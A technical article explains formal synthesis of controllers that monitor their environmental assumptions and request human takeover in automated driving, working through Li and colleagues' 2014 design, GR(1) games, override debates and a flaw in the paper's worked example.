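# Human takeover triggered by run-time monitoring of a controller's assumptions

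## Control assumptions, monitors and human takeover

An automatic controller is a program that chooses a machine's actions without a person, such as steering a car, holding an aircraft on course or moving a robot arm. Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller will do its job, or show by testing that it probably will. Both results always depend on conditions that the controller does not choose. For a car, other drivers have to stay within certain limits, the sensors have to work, and the road has to look roughly like those in the training data. One way to handle this is to check the conditions while the machine is running and ask a person to take control when one of them no longer holds. Most examples involve cars, but aircraft and robots raise the same problem.

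*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this design with a small example. Its model divides a short two-lane road into numbered squares and puts three cars on it. Car A is automatic and has to follow car B, which means that A must always be able to move to a square from which its sensors can detect B. A must also avoid collisions. Car C is another road user. A's sensors cover two squares ahead unless something blocks them. In one time step, A and C can each advance up to two squares, but B can advance only one, since a faster B could outrun A. C can move up and, within two time steps, block both A's view of B and A's way forward, and no program for A can rule this out in advance.

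B and C belong to the environment, which is everything the controller does not choose. In this model, A's own physics is also part of the environment, because the model leaves out how the car responds to its controls. A designer can get a correct controller for A by adding conditions on the environment. One condition is that when A is on square 4, B on square 6 and C on square 1, the next step must not put B on square 8 and C on square 5. If the designer assumes that a few such moves never happen, a controller exists that never loses B, but the driver of C has not agreed to avoid those moves.

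### Assumptions, guarantees and the empty promise

An assumption is a condition on the environment, the sensors or the machine under which a guarantee holds, and the guarantee is what the controller then achieves. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance, make the connection exact. A proof concerns a model *m* of the machine, together with material from the design stage such as training data, *x*. The user has a real machine *w* in whatever conditions *e* it meets on the day. The survey links the two like this:

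(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", and *u* stands for all four items together. If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the assumption A holds for this pairing of model and reality, then the real machine satisfies the operational guarantee G. Without A, the proof is still correct, but it applies only to the model.

In reactive synthesis, where a program generates a controller from a logical specification, researchers usually write the dependence as an implication: assumptions → guarantees. The program looks for a controller that makes the implication true whatever the environment does. Unfortunately, an implication with a false left-hand side is always true. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, lay out the four possible outcomes, with 1 for an outcome that meets the specification and 0 for one that does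 not:

| | Assumption violated | Assumption satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee violated | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantee satisfied | 1 | 1 |

Once the environment has broken an assumption, anything the controller does, even nothing, satisfies the specification and so scores 1. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 101st plane arrives, a controller that stops serving planes altogether still meets its specification, although ignoring one plane or responding a little late would clearly be better. The synthesis program is free to choose any of these behaviors, and can do so for an unrelated reason, such as producing a smaller circuit.

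The loss also extends to guarantees unrelated to the broken assumption. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses the example of an arbiter, a component that gives two devices turns on a shared data line in a chip. Its specification assumes only that nobody ever locks the line. It has four guarantees, including that every request eventually succeeds and that the two devices never get access together. If someone locks the line for one time step, the specification no longer requires any of the four, even though a locked line is no reason to let both devices in at once.

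A controller can even meet its specification by causing an assumption to be violated. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured, then injures a player. Li, Sadigh and colleagues use GR(1), a restricted logic that blocks part of this loophole by requiring the controller to keep its safety guarantees (those of the form "this never happens") at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. After that, the controller can again meet the specification whatever it does.

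Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose assumptions because they make synthesis succeed, rather than because they describe the world. In the car-following case, the conditions on car C were chosen this way. No controller exists without them, and nothing in the procedure measures how often real drivers make the excluded moves. The conditions would therefore be a poor basis for a safety claim if they were taken as a description of traffic. They are much easier to defend as a list of events to watch for, which is how the takeover design uses them.

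### Kinds of assumption

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin extracted 423 assumptions from their 104 papers and sorted them under 14 labels. Five kinds cover most of what matters for a takeover:

- The behaviour of other agents. Car B never advances more than one square per time step.
- The accuracy of the sensors. Car A's sensors really do cover two squares. A more realistic version, from one of the surveyed papers, allows for dropouts: in every window of *m* measurements, at most *k* go missing.
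- The machine's own dynamics. The tyres grip and the brakes slow the car as the model predicts. A blow-out ends that.
- The operating conditions. For road vehicles, the standard term is the operational design domain, which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines as the conditions in which designers specifically intend a system to function. One of its examples is a system for low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings.
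- Similarity to the training data. The observations in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data that trained and calibrated the system. If they drift away from it, error rates calculated from the old data no longer mean much.

Of all the labels the survey assigned to assumptions (an assumption could carry several), 53.8% concerned modelling, such as how the mathematics simplifies the machine, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Even papers with safety guarantees seldom stated what the sensors had to deliver, and the survey suggests that many of them may have taken good sensing for granted. This is a problem for monitoring, because engineers can't write a check for an unstated condition. Assumptions about human behaviour were rarer still, but the survey deliberately left out research on human-machine interaction, so I would not read much into their rarity.

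### Violation, failure and accident

A violated assumption, a violated guarantee and an accident are separate events that are easily confused. They tend to occur in that order, but none of them has to lead to the next.

In an example from SAE International, a brief violation of an assumption has no further consequences. A highway driving system that needs clearly visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where the lines have faded. It uses a digital map and the position of the vehicle in front until the lines return. Further on, the lines disappear for longer, and the system asks the driver to intervene. SAE International does not necessarily count the brief lapse as leaving the operational design domain. One could say that the real assumption was closer to "the lines are not missing for long", and that "the lines are visible" was stricter than necessary.

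A guarantee can be violated without an accident. If C cuts in and car A loses B, A has failed at its task, but there has been no collision. An accident can also happen when every guarantee holds, because a guarantee covers only what its designers wrote into it. Car A's specification forbids collisions with B and C but does not mention pedestrians. If the guarantee fails while all the assumptions hold (the 0 in the table above), the fault lies in the design or the code.

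A takeover design depends on the time between the violation of an assumption and the violation of a guarantee. SAE International describes a car that loses one of its radar sensors, asks the driver to intervene, and then keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down, so that the driver can take over in an orderly way. But a takeover during this time can be unnecessary, because many violated assumptions would not lead to a violated guarantee even if no one intervened. For example, Li, Sadigh and colleagues note that a car blocking the path may yield.

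### Monitors and takeover requests

A run-time monitor is a program that reads observations during operation and reports whether a stated condition holds. *Safe AI* (2022) describes a monitor that notifies another module of a violation, and that module isolates the cause and attempts a recovery. In a takeover design, the monitor notifies a person instead. The reason to check during operation is that proofs rest on models and assumptions from the design stage, and nobody can fully anticipate what a learning system will encounter in use, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

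Monitoring a controller's assumptions can give earlier warning than monitoring the guarantee itself. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) gives the example of a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object. A monitor that measured this distance directly would report a violation only when the car was already too close. Seshia and colleagues, three of the four people behind the 2014 design, want the car to also track traffic lights, the speed of nearby vehicles, whether a human is driving them and what that human seems to intend. From these observations, the designer would extract conditions that are sufficient to keep the distance safe.

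Seshia and colleagues set two requirements for monitorable assumptions. The machine must be able to check them efficiently, and where there is a human operator, it should be possible to translate them into an explanation that the operator understands. The ideal assumption is the weakest one that still secures the guarantee, because it fails least often. An assumption that is also easy to check and explain may have to be stronger, and a stronger assumption will sometimes fail when the guarantee is not in danger, causing a needless alarm. Seshia and colleagues reported that extracting monitorable assumptions was feasible in simple cases but needed more research to become practical.

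*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should specify for every condition they monitor: the assumption itself, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. I would stress the deadline, since an alarm is useless if it arrives too late for a safe intervention. Monitors themselves also fail when their data is stale, their thresholds are wrong, or they raise so many alerts that people stop paying attention to them.

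A takeover request is the signal for the operator to assume control. SAE International calls it a "request to intervene", and the term in regulations is "transition demand". Whether it helps depends heavily on the takeover time, the time from the request to the operator's first deliberate control input.

### In the loop, on the loop, on call

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) distinguishes three positions for a person. A human in the loop approves each action before the machine carries it out, which suits slow, separate decisions such as planning a trajectory. A human on the loop supervises the machine as it acts by itself, receiving status updates and giving guidance. When the human is out of the loop, for instance because regular contact is impossible, the machine acts independently, perhaps after some initial instructions.

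A person whom the machine calls only when needed is more or less out of the loop until the request comes and is the controller afterwards, so none of these descriptions fits very well. SAE International distinguishes monitoring from being receptive. A person can hear a fire alarm, for example, without having been watching it. A driver who supervises adaptive cruise control has to notice without any prompt that the gap in a curve is too small, and brake. A driver on call has to respond to a request, or to something as obvious as a tyre blow-out, but does not have to look for problems. That is left to the monitor, and if it misses a subtle violation, quite possibly nobody is watching for it.

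Li, Sadigh and colleagues call their design "human-in-the-loop", although it is meant to need the human only occasionally. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to such loose use of the phrase. They argue that it suggests safety without specifying what the person does, and that it blurs the difference between a control loop, in which a person's decision changes what the machine does, and an information loop, in which a person is only kept informed. Their main target is decision software in fields such as healthcare and finance, and they accept that a machine with sensors and actuators can have a real loop with a person in it. Takeover designs therefore escape part of the criticism, but the label still leaves out what the operator can see and how long they have to act.

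*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly argues that, with AI agents, each position gives the person different information, a different delay and a different workload, and that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in its execution. Approving every action does not solve this problem either. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to talks on autonomous weapons as saying that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment".

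### The 2013 levels of automation

The driver on call came into the 2014 design from a policy document. The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had sorted vehicles into five levels the year before, in NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* (2013):

| Level | Name | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Controls everything; the car may give warnings |
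| 1 | Function-specific automation | Keeps overall control, with help from separate functions such as cruise control |
| 2 | Combined function automation | May take hands and feet off the controls, but watches the road and must be ready without warning |
| 3 | Limited self-driving automation | Hands over all safety-critical functions in certain conditions; need not watch constantly, but stays available |
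| 4 | Full self-driving automation | Gives a destination; need not be available during the trip |

The important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 system can give up control without warning, which is tolerable only because the driver is watching. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching, so the car has to provide a "sufficiently comfortable transition time". NHTSA's example is a car that detects a construction area ahead and signals to the driver to take over again. NHTSA's press release named the Google car of the time as an example of Level 3.

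SAE International's later scale runs from 0 to 5, so its levels do not all match those in the 2013 document. SAE Level 3 still requires a person to be ready to take over. SAE Level 4 covers systems that work only within their operational design domain but can stop safely without human help, whereas Level 4 in the 2013 document means a car that handles the entire trip.

NHTSA described what a Level 3 car should do, but not how designers should identify the conditions that call for a handover or how many seconds count as a comfortable transition time. Li, Sadigh and colleagues addressed how to identify the conditions and left the transition time for the designer to specify. They turned the Level 3 description into formal requirements: the request must be based on what the system has observed so far, not on predictions; it must come early enough for the driver to respond; the system must call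 on the driver as little as possible; and the automatic controller must keep working correctly in the meantime.

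## How the automatic controller, the advisory monitor and the operator work together

In the design that Li and colleagues published in 2014, the automatic controller drives, the advisory controller determines when to request the operator's help, and the operator can take the controls at any time.

Both controllers are Mealy machines, a type of finite-state machine with two rules. For a machine in state *q* that receives input *x*, the rule ρ gives the next state, ρ(*q*, *x*), and the rule δ gives the output, δ(*q*, *x*). In the car-following example, the input at each time step is where B and C have moved, the output is A's next square, and the state is essentially the current position of all three cars. The advisory controller uses the same positions, but its output is a single true-or-false signal.

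In the formal model, the operator is a third machine with the same inputs and outputs as the automatic controller. This keeps the notation simple without restricting the operator, because the model allows any relation between what the operator observes and does. For example, a driver may brake one day and accelerate the next in identical traffic. Li and colleagues left more realistic driver models to future work. Sadigh (2017) did the same three years later in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis that restates the design.

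### The auto and active signals

The advisory controller sends a signal named *auto* to both the automatic controller and the operator. The signal is true in normal operation and turns false when a monitored assumption fails, which is the takeover request. Another signal, *active*, indicates whether the operator has taken control. It becomes true when a sensor detects, for example, that the driver has pressed a pedal, pushed a dashboard button or put their hands on the wheel. While *active* is true, the operator's output replaces that of the automatic controller.

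| auto | active | Situation | Whose output reaches the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | Normal automatic operation | Automatic controller |
| true | true | The operator has taken over without a request | Operator |
| false | true | The operator has answered a request | Operator |
| false | false | The operator has received a request but has not acted | Automatic controller |

The last column depends only on *active*. The advisory controller can signal for a handover but can't carry one out, so if the operator ignores the signal, the same program keeps driving.

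This makes the bottom row the most delicate of the four. Suppose the driver of car A is reading when C cuts in, and *auto* turns false. Until the driver touches the controls, the automatic controller keeps choosing A's squares, although an assumption behind its proof has just failed. Switching it off immediately would be worse, because nobody would be driving. The automatic controller must therefore stay safe for a while after the alarm, and much of the formal work goes into making that possible.

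The model's advisory controller is stateless (it has no memory of earlier alarms), so a real system would also need something to hold the request until the operator responds. The model also assumes that the *active* sensor is perfect. If hands on the wheel are enough to set it, a driver who merely rests a hand there could take control of the car unintentionally.

### The four criteria

The four criteria state precisely the requirements that Li and colleagues drew from the 2013 policy document. They rely on a function F that marks states as failure-prone. A counterstrategy is a plan by which the environment can force the controller to break its guarantee. F(*q*) is true if *q* belongs to a counterstrategy that, at *q*, either forces an immediate violation or has trapped the system in one. The criteria can be stated without the procedure for finding these states.

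- Monitoring: the advisory controller must be able to settle the value of *auto* from what has happened so far, up to and including the environment's latest move. It may use history but not predictions.
- Minimally intervening: the alarms must minimise a cost with two parts. One is the probability that, once *auto* is false, the environment will eventually force the automatic controller into a failure. The other is the cost of having the operator in control.
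- Prescient: *auto* must turn false at least T steps before any failure-prone state, where T is a whole number that the designer chooses to match the operator's response time.
- Conditionally correct: as long as *auto* is true, the current state must not be failure-prone. If *auto* turns false in state *q*, no state that the system can reach from *q* within the next T − 1 steps may be failure-prone either.

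The advisory controller can give early warning without breaking the ban on predictions because the synthesis program computes, at the design stage, which moves by other cars could lead to trouble T or more steps later. During the drive, the controller only has to detect one of those moves when it happens.

Prescience and the last part of conditional correctness are nearly the same requirement. With T = 5, an alarm at step 0 means that the earliest failure-prone state can come at step 5. If each step lasted half a second, the driver would have 2.5 seconds, the top of the 1 to 2.5 second range that Li and colleagues cite for drivers' reaction times. In their car-following example, T is only 1, so there is no guaranteed safe step after the alarm. The alarm comes as C moves to square 5 and B to square 8, and A can lose B on the next step.

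Reducing one part of the cost tends to increase the other. An alarm far from any failure leaves the environment many chances to behave well, so a failure is less likely to follow, but the operator has to spend longer in control. The early alarms that do best on the first part are also the most likely to be needless. "Minimally intervening" therefore means minimal according to a cost function that the designer has partly chosen, and does not guarantee few false alarms.

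Sadigh later called conditional correctness "safe autonomy", with the same formal content. The older name is more accurate because the safety guarantee ends shortly after the alarm.

### What the proof covers

By the main theorem, if a controller can meet the specification without help, the synthesis procedure returns that controller and no operator is necessary. Otherwise, it returns an automatic controller and an advisory controller that, combined with an operator, meet all four criteria.

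The theorem has two conditions, both stated in footnotes. First, the procedure must derive the alarms from the environment's fastest counterstrategy, because a faster one could cause trouble in fewer than T steps. Second, the system must start at least T steps away from any failure-prone state. For a car, this means a driver shouldn't be able to switch the automation on when trouble is closer than that, because no alarm could come early enough.

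The advisory controller also monitors only the assumptions that the procedure added to make a controller possible, not those the designer wrote down at the start, such as that B never advances more than one square per step. If B did advance farther, *auto* could stay true even though the proof no longer applied. A designer could add monitors for these original assumptions, but the theorem would not guarantee T steps of warning before their violation led to a failure.

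The warning period seems to have another gap. The proof counts steps along legal moves, which are moves that respect car A's own safety rules. But the alarm sounds because an assumption has failed, and from then on the specification no longer requires A to move legally. The criteria clearly require safe behaviour for T − 1 more steps. To guarantee this, a designer would probably have to add a rule that the automatic controller keeps obeying its safety rules after an alarm.

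The theorem does not cover how well the operator drives. The operator can be any relation, so a driver who takes over on time and steers into car C is consistent with every criterion, as is a driver who takes over without a request. The theorem also does not cover what happens after the warning period, by which time the model assumes that the operator has taken over.

Bloem and colleagues discussed the design in the year it appeared and recommended scepticism about assumptions concerning any component whose work a human operator does. They also pointed out that a system can call on a person only in specific settings. They were most interested in the idea of comparing the environment's actual behaviour with a counterstrategy, which doesn't require a human to be present. The system can keep working towards its guarantees until the environment actually starts to act like an adversary, instead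 of stopping because the worst case is possible.

### Who may override whom

In the 2014 design, the operator's decisions always take precedence over the automatic controller's. Li and colleagues contrast this with a 2012 design by Vasudevan and colleagues, in which the controller learns a model of the driver, measures the threat and replaces the driver's input when the threat is high enough. Li and colleagues consider it unsafe to let an automatic controller override a person, especially because "it is hard to fully model the environment".

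They give this reason briefly and don't test it. Their own alarms also come from a model of the environment, so modelling errors affect both designs. In a takeover design, such an error causes a missing or needless request, and the person can still decide what to do. If the machine can override the driver, the same error can make it act against a driver who has seen something that the model leaves out.

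Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue for the opposite position with a simple probability model. A car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does not react. The computer has to recognise that the situation is unsafe (U) and that the driver is taking no action (NA). It can then either warn the driver or brake by itself. With quotation marks for the computer's judgement, the probabilities of preventing the accident are:

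Warning: P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA) × P(driver acts | warning)

Braking: P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA)

A warning prevents an accident only if the driver also responds properly. This multiplies its chance of success by a factor that can't be greater than 1, so it can never do better than automatic braking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computer recognises the danger with probability 0.95 and the driver's inaction with probability 0.99, and that drivers respond properly to 80% of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents about 94% of these accidents, and warnings prevent about 75%.

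False alarms are equally likely whether the computer warns the driver or acts itself, but they do more harm when it acts. Needless emergency braking can get the car hit from behind, while a needless warning is only a nuisance. The computer could make fewer mistakes by collecting more information and deciding as late as possible. Waiting is less of a problem for automatic braking than for a warning, which has to leave the driver time to react. Takeover requests have the same weakness as warnings, since a larger T forces the alarm to come earlier, when there is less evidence of danger.

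Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. "Hard protection" temporarily ignores the driver's steering. "Soft protection" makes the wheel stiffer, but the driver can overcome it by pushing harder. In earlier driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, in which the computer never made mistakes, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people are willing to let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it prevent them from doing what they want. Soft protection is their compromise, and it is fairly close to the 2014 position because it leaves the final decision to the driver.

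Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, use reactive synthesis, as Li and colleagues did, but let the machine override the driver. (HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems.) The roles are almost reversed, because here the human drives from the start and the automation supervises. The driver follows another car on a single-lane road and chooses the acceleration. The controller watches the time headway, which is the gap divided by the follower's speed, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference between the two speeds. It also predicts one or two steps ahead, which the monitoring criterion of 2014 would forbid. It has three modes:

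| Mode | Condition | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Both times are above their warning thresholds | Passes on the driver's acceleration |
| Advisory | At least one is below its warning threshold, but neither is below its minimum | Gives a hint to check the gap again |
| Intervention | At least one is below its minimum | Overrides the driver and brakes |

The argument for the intervention mode is that a slight alert may be enough if the system notices an inattentive driver early, but if the driver doesn't respond, only braking can prevent the collision. One of the formal objectives is to stay out of this mode unless there is a hazard. At one point in a published simulation, the driver chooses to accelerate while the recorded time headway is 0, and the controller brakes instead. But the published record does not fully match the stated rules. In two rows marked as nominal,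 the car speeds up although the driver chose to brake or hold a steady speed, and the paper does not explain why.

Unlike the 2014 design, the 2025 design tries to guarantee safety while a person is driving, so it needs a model of the driver. Hajnorouzi and colleagues started with a simulated driver built on ACT-R, a psychological model of how people perceive, decide and act. They used a learning algorithm that queried the simulated driver repeatedly and condensed its behaviour into a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions. The guarantee holds only if the human driver behaves as this state machine does. The design has not yet been tried with real drivers. Hajnorouzi and colleagues also planned a method for correcting the human model when a simulation exposes a failure, but had not yet applied it.

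The objection from 2014 also applies here. The car in front follows a predefined speed profile and there is no car behind, so the simulation can't show a collision from the rear, the main harm that Inagaki and Sheridan expected from mistaken braking. The case for an override is strongest when the danger is easy to measure and the response is narrow, as with braking for a car directly ahead. It is much weaker for steering in mixed traffic, where the driver may well have information that the controller lacks.

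In *An Algorithm for Supervised Driving of Cooperative Semi-Autonomous Vehicles (Extended)*, Altché, Qian and de La Fortelle (2017) apply overrides to several cars whose paths cross, for example at an intersection or a highway entry. A supervisor checks all the drivers' inputs and, when they would lead to an unsafe situation, changes them as little as possible. This is a harder case for the 2014 position, because each driver controls only one of the cars involved.

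Even when a design gives the human priority over the automation, the human's attempt to take control may fail. In *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), the automation can regain control from the human only if both agree. If the human tries to take control without the automation's agreement, the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, because of interface delays or the way the system resolves conflicting commands. In the 2014 model, *p* is in effect 1. *Flip-Team* treats the human and the automation as a team with one shared cost. Let Δ be the amount by which the expected future cost is lower under human control, and *h* the cost to the human of switching. An attempt gains *p*Δ on average, so it is worth making only if Δ is at least *h*/*p*. If *p* falls from 1 to 0.5, the smallest Δ that justifies an attempt doubles.

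*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses the same equations but defines *p* as the likelihood that the person intervenes at all, and leaves measuring it in real operators to future work. The two meanings of *p* call for different remedies, since a slow interface needs better engineering, while a tired or overly trusting operator may need an alert or a lighter workload.

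The system can also tell the person what to avoid instead of overriding anyone. Tumova and Dimarogonas (2015), in *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems*, compute an "adviser" that lists the human actions to rule out in each state, and choose the list that restricts the person least. In their example, a human and a robot assemble a product from shared parts, and the advice is not to reach for a part that the robot is holding. Safety is guaranteed only if the person follows the advice, although after a lapse the system can switch to substitute advice if any exists. Like the 2014 design, this method identifies moves that must not happen if the controller is to succeed. The robot's human colleague can be told about those moves, whereas in the driving example they are made by the driver of car C, whom car A can only watch.

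## Computing which environment moves should trigger a warning

A designer can apply the four criteria only after finding the failure-prone states and the environment moves that lead to them. Li and colleagues compute both. When no controller can meet the specification without help, their program works out how the environment could force a failure and uses this to list the moves to watch for.

### Temporal logic and GR(1) specifications

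The program's input is a specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing how things change over a sequence of time steps. Its basic statements are simply true or false at each step, such as "car A can see car B". Besides the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if", LTL has operators for time:

- X p: p is true at the next step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
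- p U q: q becomes true at some point, and p is true until then.

The formula GF p means that p is true infinitely often, so at any point in time, p will be true again later. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must keep returning to a kitchen, written GF kitchen, and must go to the meeting room right after each kitchen visit, written G(kitchen → X room).

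The second formula is a safety property. If the robot leaves the kitchen for the lab, it violates the formula permanently, and a monitor can identify the step where this happened. GF kitchen is a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually. No finite record can show that the robot has violated it, because the robot may still visit the kitchen later.

Synthesis from unrestricted LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Li and colleagues therefore use GR(1), in which the assumptions and the guarantees each consist of a condition on the starting state, rules for single steps (G B) and fairness conditions (GF B). The rules for a step may refer to current and next values, but the environment's rules can't refer to the controller's next output because the environment moves first. Synthesis then takes time polynomial in the number of possible states,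 although each extra true-or-false variable can double that number.

### Synthesis as a game

The program treats synthesis as a game between the environment, which controls the inputs, and the system, which controls the outputs. A state of the game is one assignment of values to all the variables. In each round, the environment picks the next inputs within its rules, then the system sees them and picks the next outputs within its own rules. The system loses if it has no legal output left. If the game goes on forever, the system wins if it meets all its fairness guarantees or the environment violates one of its fairness assumptions.

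If the system can always win, the specification is realizable, and the winning strategy becomes the automatic controller. Otherwise, the environment has a counterstrategy. A specification can be satisfiable and still unrealizable. For example, car A will keep B in view on many drives, but no program for A can ensure that it always does. Alur and colleagues (2013) study unrealizable specifications in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*. They often trace the problem to missing assumptions, because designers usually start with a rough and incomplete model of the environment.

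The counterstrategy graph contains every way the game can go when the environment follows its plan and the system makes any legal reply. Each node combines a state of the game with the state of the environment's memory, since the plan may depend on what has already happened. Each edge represents one environment move and one legal system reply.

A designer can defeat the counterstrategy by assuming that the environment never makes some of these moves. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) describes the usual loop, which computes a counterstrategy, adds an assumption that rules it out, and repeats until a controller exists. In Li and colleagues' adaptation, the advisory controller monitors the added assumptions, so the choice of assumptions determines when the operator gets a takeover request.

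### From the graph to the alarms

The procedure for an unrealizable specification has seven steps.

1. Mark the failure-prone nodes. A node without outgoing edges is "failure-imminent": after the environment's next move, the system has no reply that keeps its safety guarantees. A node on a cycle is "failure-doomed", because the environment can keep the game going around forever without the system meeting all its fairness guarantees.
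2. Contract the cycles. Replace each group of nodes that can all reach one another with a single node, so that the graph no longer contains cycles.
3. Give each edge a cost. An edge into a failure-prone node costs 1. Any other edge that leaves a node *q* costs pen(*q*) × len(*q*) / c(*q*). Here len(*q*) is the number of edges on the shortest path from *q* to a failure-prone node, c(*q*) is the number of legal moves the environment has at *q*, and pen(*q*) is a penalty that the designer sets low enough to keep the cost below 1.
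4. Remove the nodes that are too close to failure, which are those within T − 1 steps of a failure-prone node. For T = 1, these are just the failure-prone nodes themselves.
5. Find the minimum cut. Link an artificial source to every node that has no incoming edge and an artificial sink to every node that has no outgoing edge, at costs too high for these links to be worth cutting. Then find the cheapest set of edges whose removal leaves no path from source to sink. Standard algorithms do this quickly.
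6. Turn each cut edge into an assumption of the form G(a → ¬X b): when the game is in state a, the environment's next move is not b.
7. Add the assumptions to the specification and synthesize the automatic controller. The advisory controller is a small program that sets *auto* to false when the environment makes one of the excluded moves. If the environment still has another counterstrategy, start again with that one.

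The cost formula stands in for the two-part cost in the "minimally intervening" criterion. Dividing by c(*q*) lowers an edge's cost when the environment has many other moves available, and multiplying by len(*q*) raises the cost of early alarms. Sadigh describes the choice of edges as a way to set how conservative the design is, since cuts near the start prevent all later trouble, while cuts near the failure interfere less. An older method removes edges from the whole game instead, but finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so it can become infeasible for large games. Working on the counterstrategy is easier, but the program still has to list the graph node by node, which limits the size of the problems it can handle.

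The proof of the main theorem follows the construction. The alarms meet the monitoring criterion because each assumption mentions only the current state and the environment's next move. Every cut edge starts at a node that survived step 4 and is at least T steps from failure, which ensures prescience and conditional correctness. Because the cut is minimum under the cost function in step 3, intervention is minimal.

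This argument needs the theorem's two footnoted conditions because the graph of a slower counterstrategy would overstate the distance to a failure, and step 4 would remove any starting node too close to a failure.

### The x and y example by hand

Li and colleagues illustrate the procedure with one input, x, and one output, y. The only assumption is that x is false infinitely often (GF ¬x). The system must keep y false whenever x is false (G(¬x → ¬y)) and must make y true infinitely often (GF y). No controller can guarantee both requirements, because the environment can satisfy its assumption by keeping x false forever, which forces y to stay false.

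This plan gives a counterstrategy graph with four nodes:

| Node | x | y | Environment's next move | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start 1 | true | true | x false | D |
| Start 2 | true | false | x false | D |
| Start 3 | false | false | x false | D |
| D | false | false | x false | D |

No start has x false and y true, because that would break the system's safety rule. Start 3 and D have the same values and differ only in the environment's memory.

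D has an edge to itself, so it is failure-doomed, and contracting the cycle just removes that edge. The other three edges all lead into D and cost 1 each. With T = 1, the only way to cut every path to D is to cut all three, at a total cost of 3. Step 6 turns them into three assumptions, one for each starting state a:

G(a → ¬X ¬x)

x must be true at the next step, whichever of the three legal states the game is in. T cannot be larger here because every starting state is one step from D.

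### Assumptions that contradict each other

The three added assumptions force x to be true at every step after the first, but the original assumption requires x to be false infinitely often. As long as the system obeys its own safety rule, the environment can't satisfy both, so the left-hand side of the implication is always false and the repaired specification holds only vacuously. For example, a program that keeps y false forever satisfies it, even though the specification was meant to make y true infinitely often.

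The alarms are no better, because any environment that satisfies the original assumption must make x false at some point after the first step, which triggers a takeover request. If x alternated between true and false, a controller that copied x to y would meet both guarantees forever, but the advisory controller would call the operator the first time x turned false. Li and colleagues do not mention the contradiction, and Sadigh's thesis repeats the example unchanged. The theorem does not exclude such cases, because it doesn't require the added assumptions to be compatible with the original ones.

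*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) uses an established test that would catch this. The test removes the system's rules and gives the system an unreachable goal. The system can then win only by making an assumption fail, and if it can do that, the assumptions are not "well-separated" from the system's behaviour. The repaired x and y specification fails the test because the system can keep y false, which makes the assumptions impossible to satisfy together. The original specification passes because the environment can make x false whatever the system does. The test is an ordinary GR(1) computation, so a designer could easily add it after step 7.

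Conner and colleagues also show that formally correct but useless controllers are a practical problem. They synthesized controllers for tasks that included flying a small quadcopter, and compared several ways of specifying how a robot should retry failed actions. Some of the controllers satisfied their specifications but could enter cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. Only one way of specifying retries produced usable controllers in all six comparisons. Their software now checks each controller for such cycles and will not deploy one that has them.

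### Conditions that no monitor can see fail

In the x and y example, the much weaker assumption that x is true infinitely often (GF x) would have been enough. The controller that copies x to y then works, and the new assumption is compatible with the old one, since x can alternate. But the procedure can't produce this assumption, because step 6 only excludes single moves. A monitor could not use it either, because even if x has been false for 1,000 steps, it may still become true at the next one. Bloem and colleagues point out that one can never detect at any point in time that a liveness property has failed.

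One solution is to set a deadline, such as "x is true at least once in every 20 steps". A monitor can detect a missed deadline, and the copying controller still works as long as the deadline is met. But the specification gives no reason to choose 20, and an environment that takes 21 steps will cause a needless alarm.

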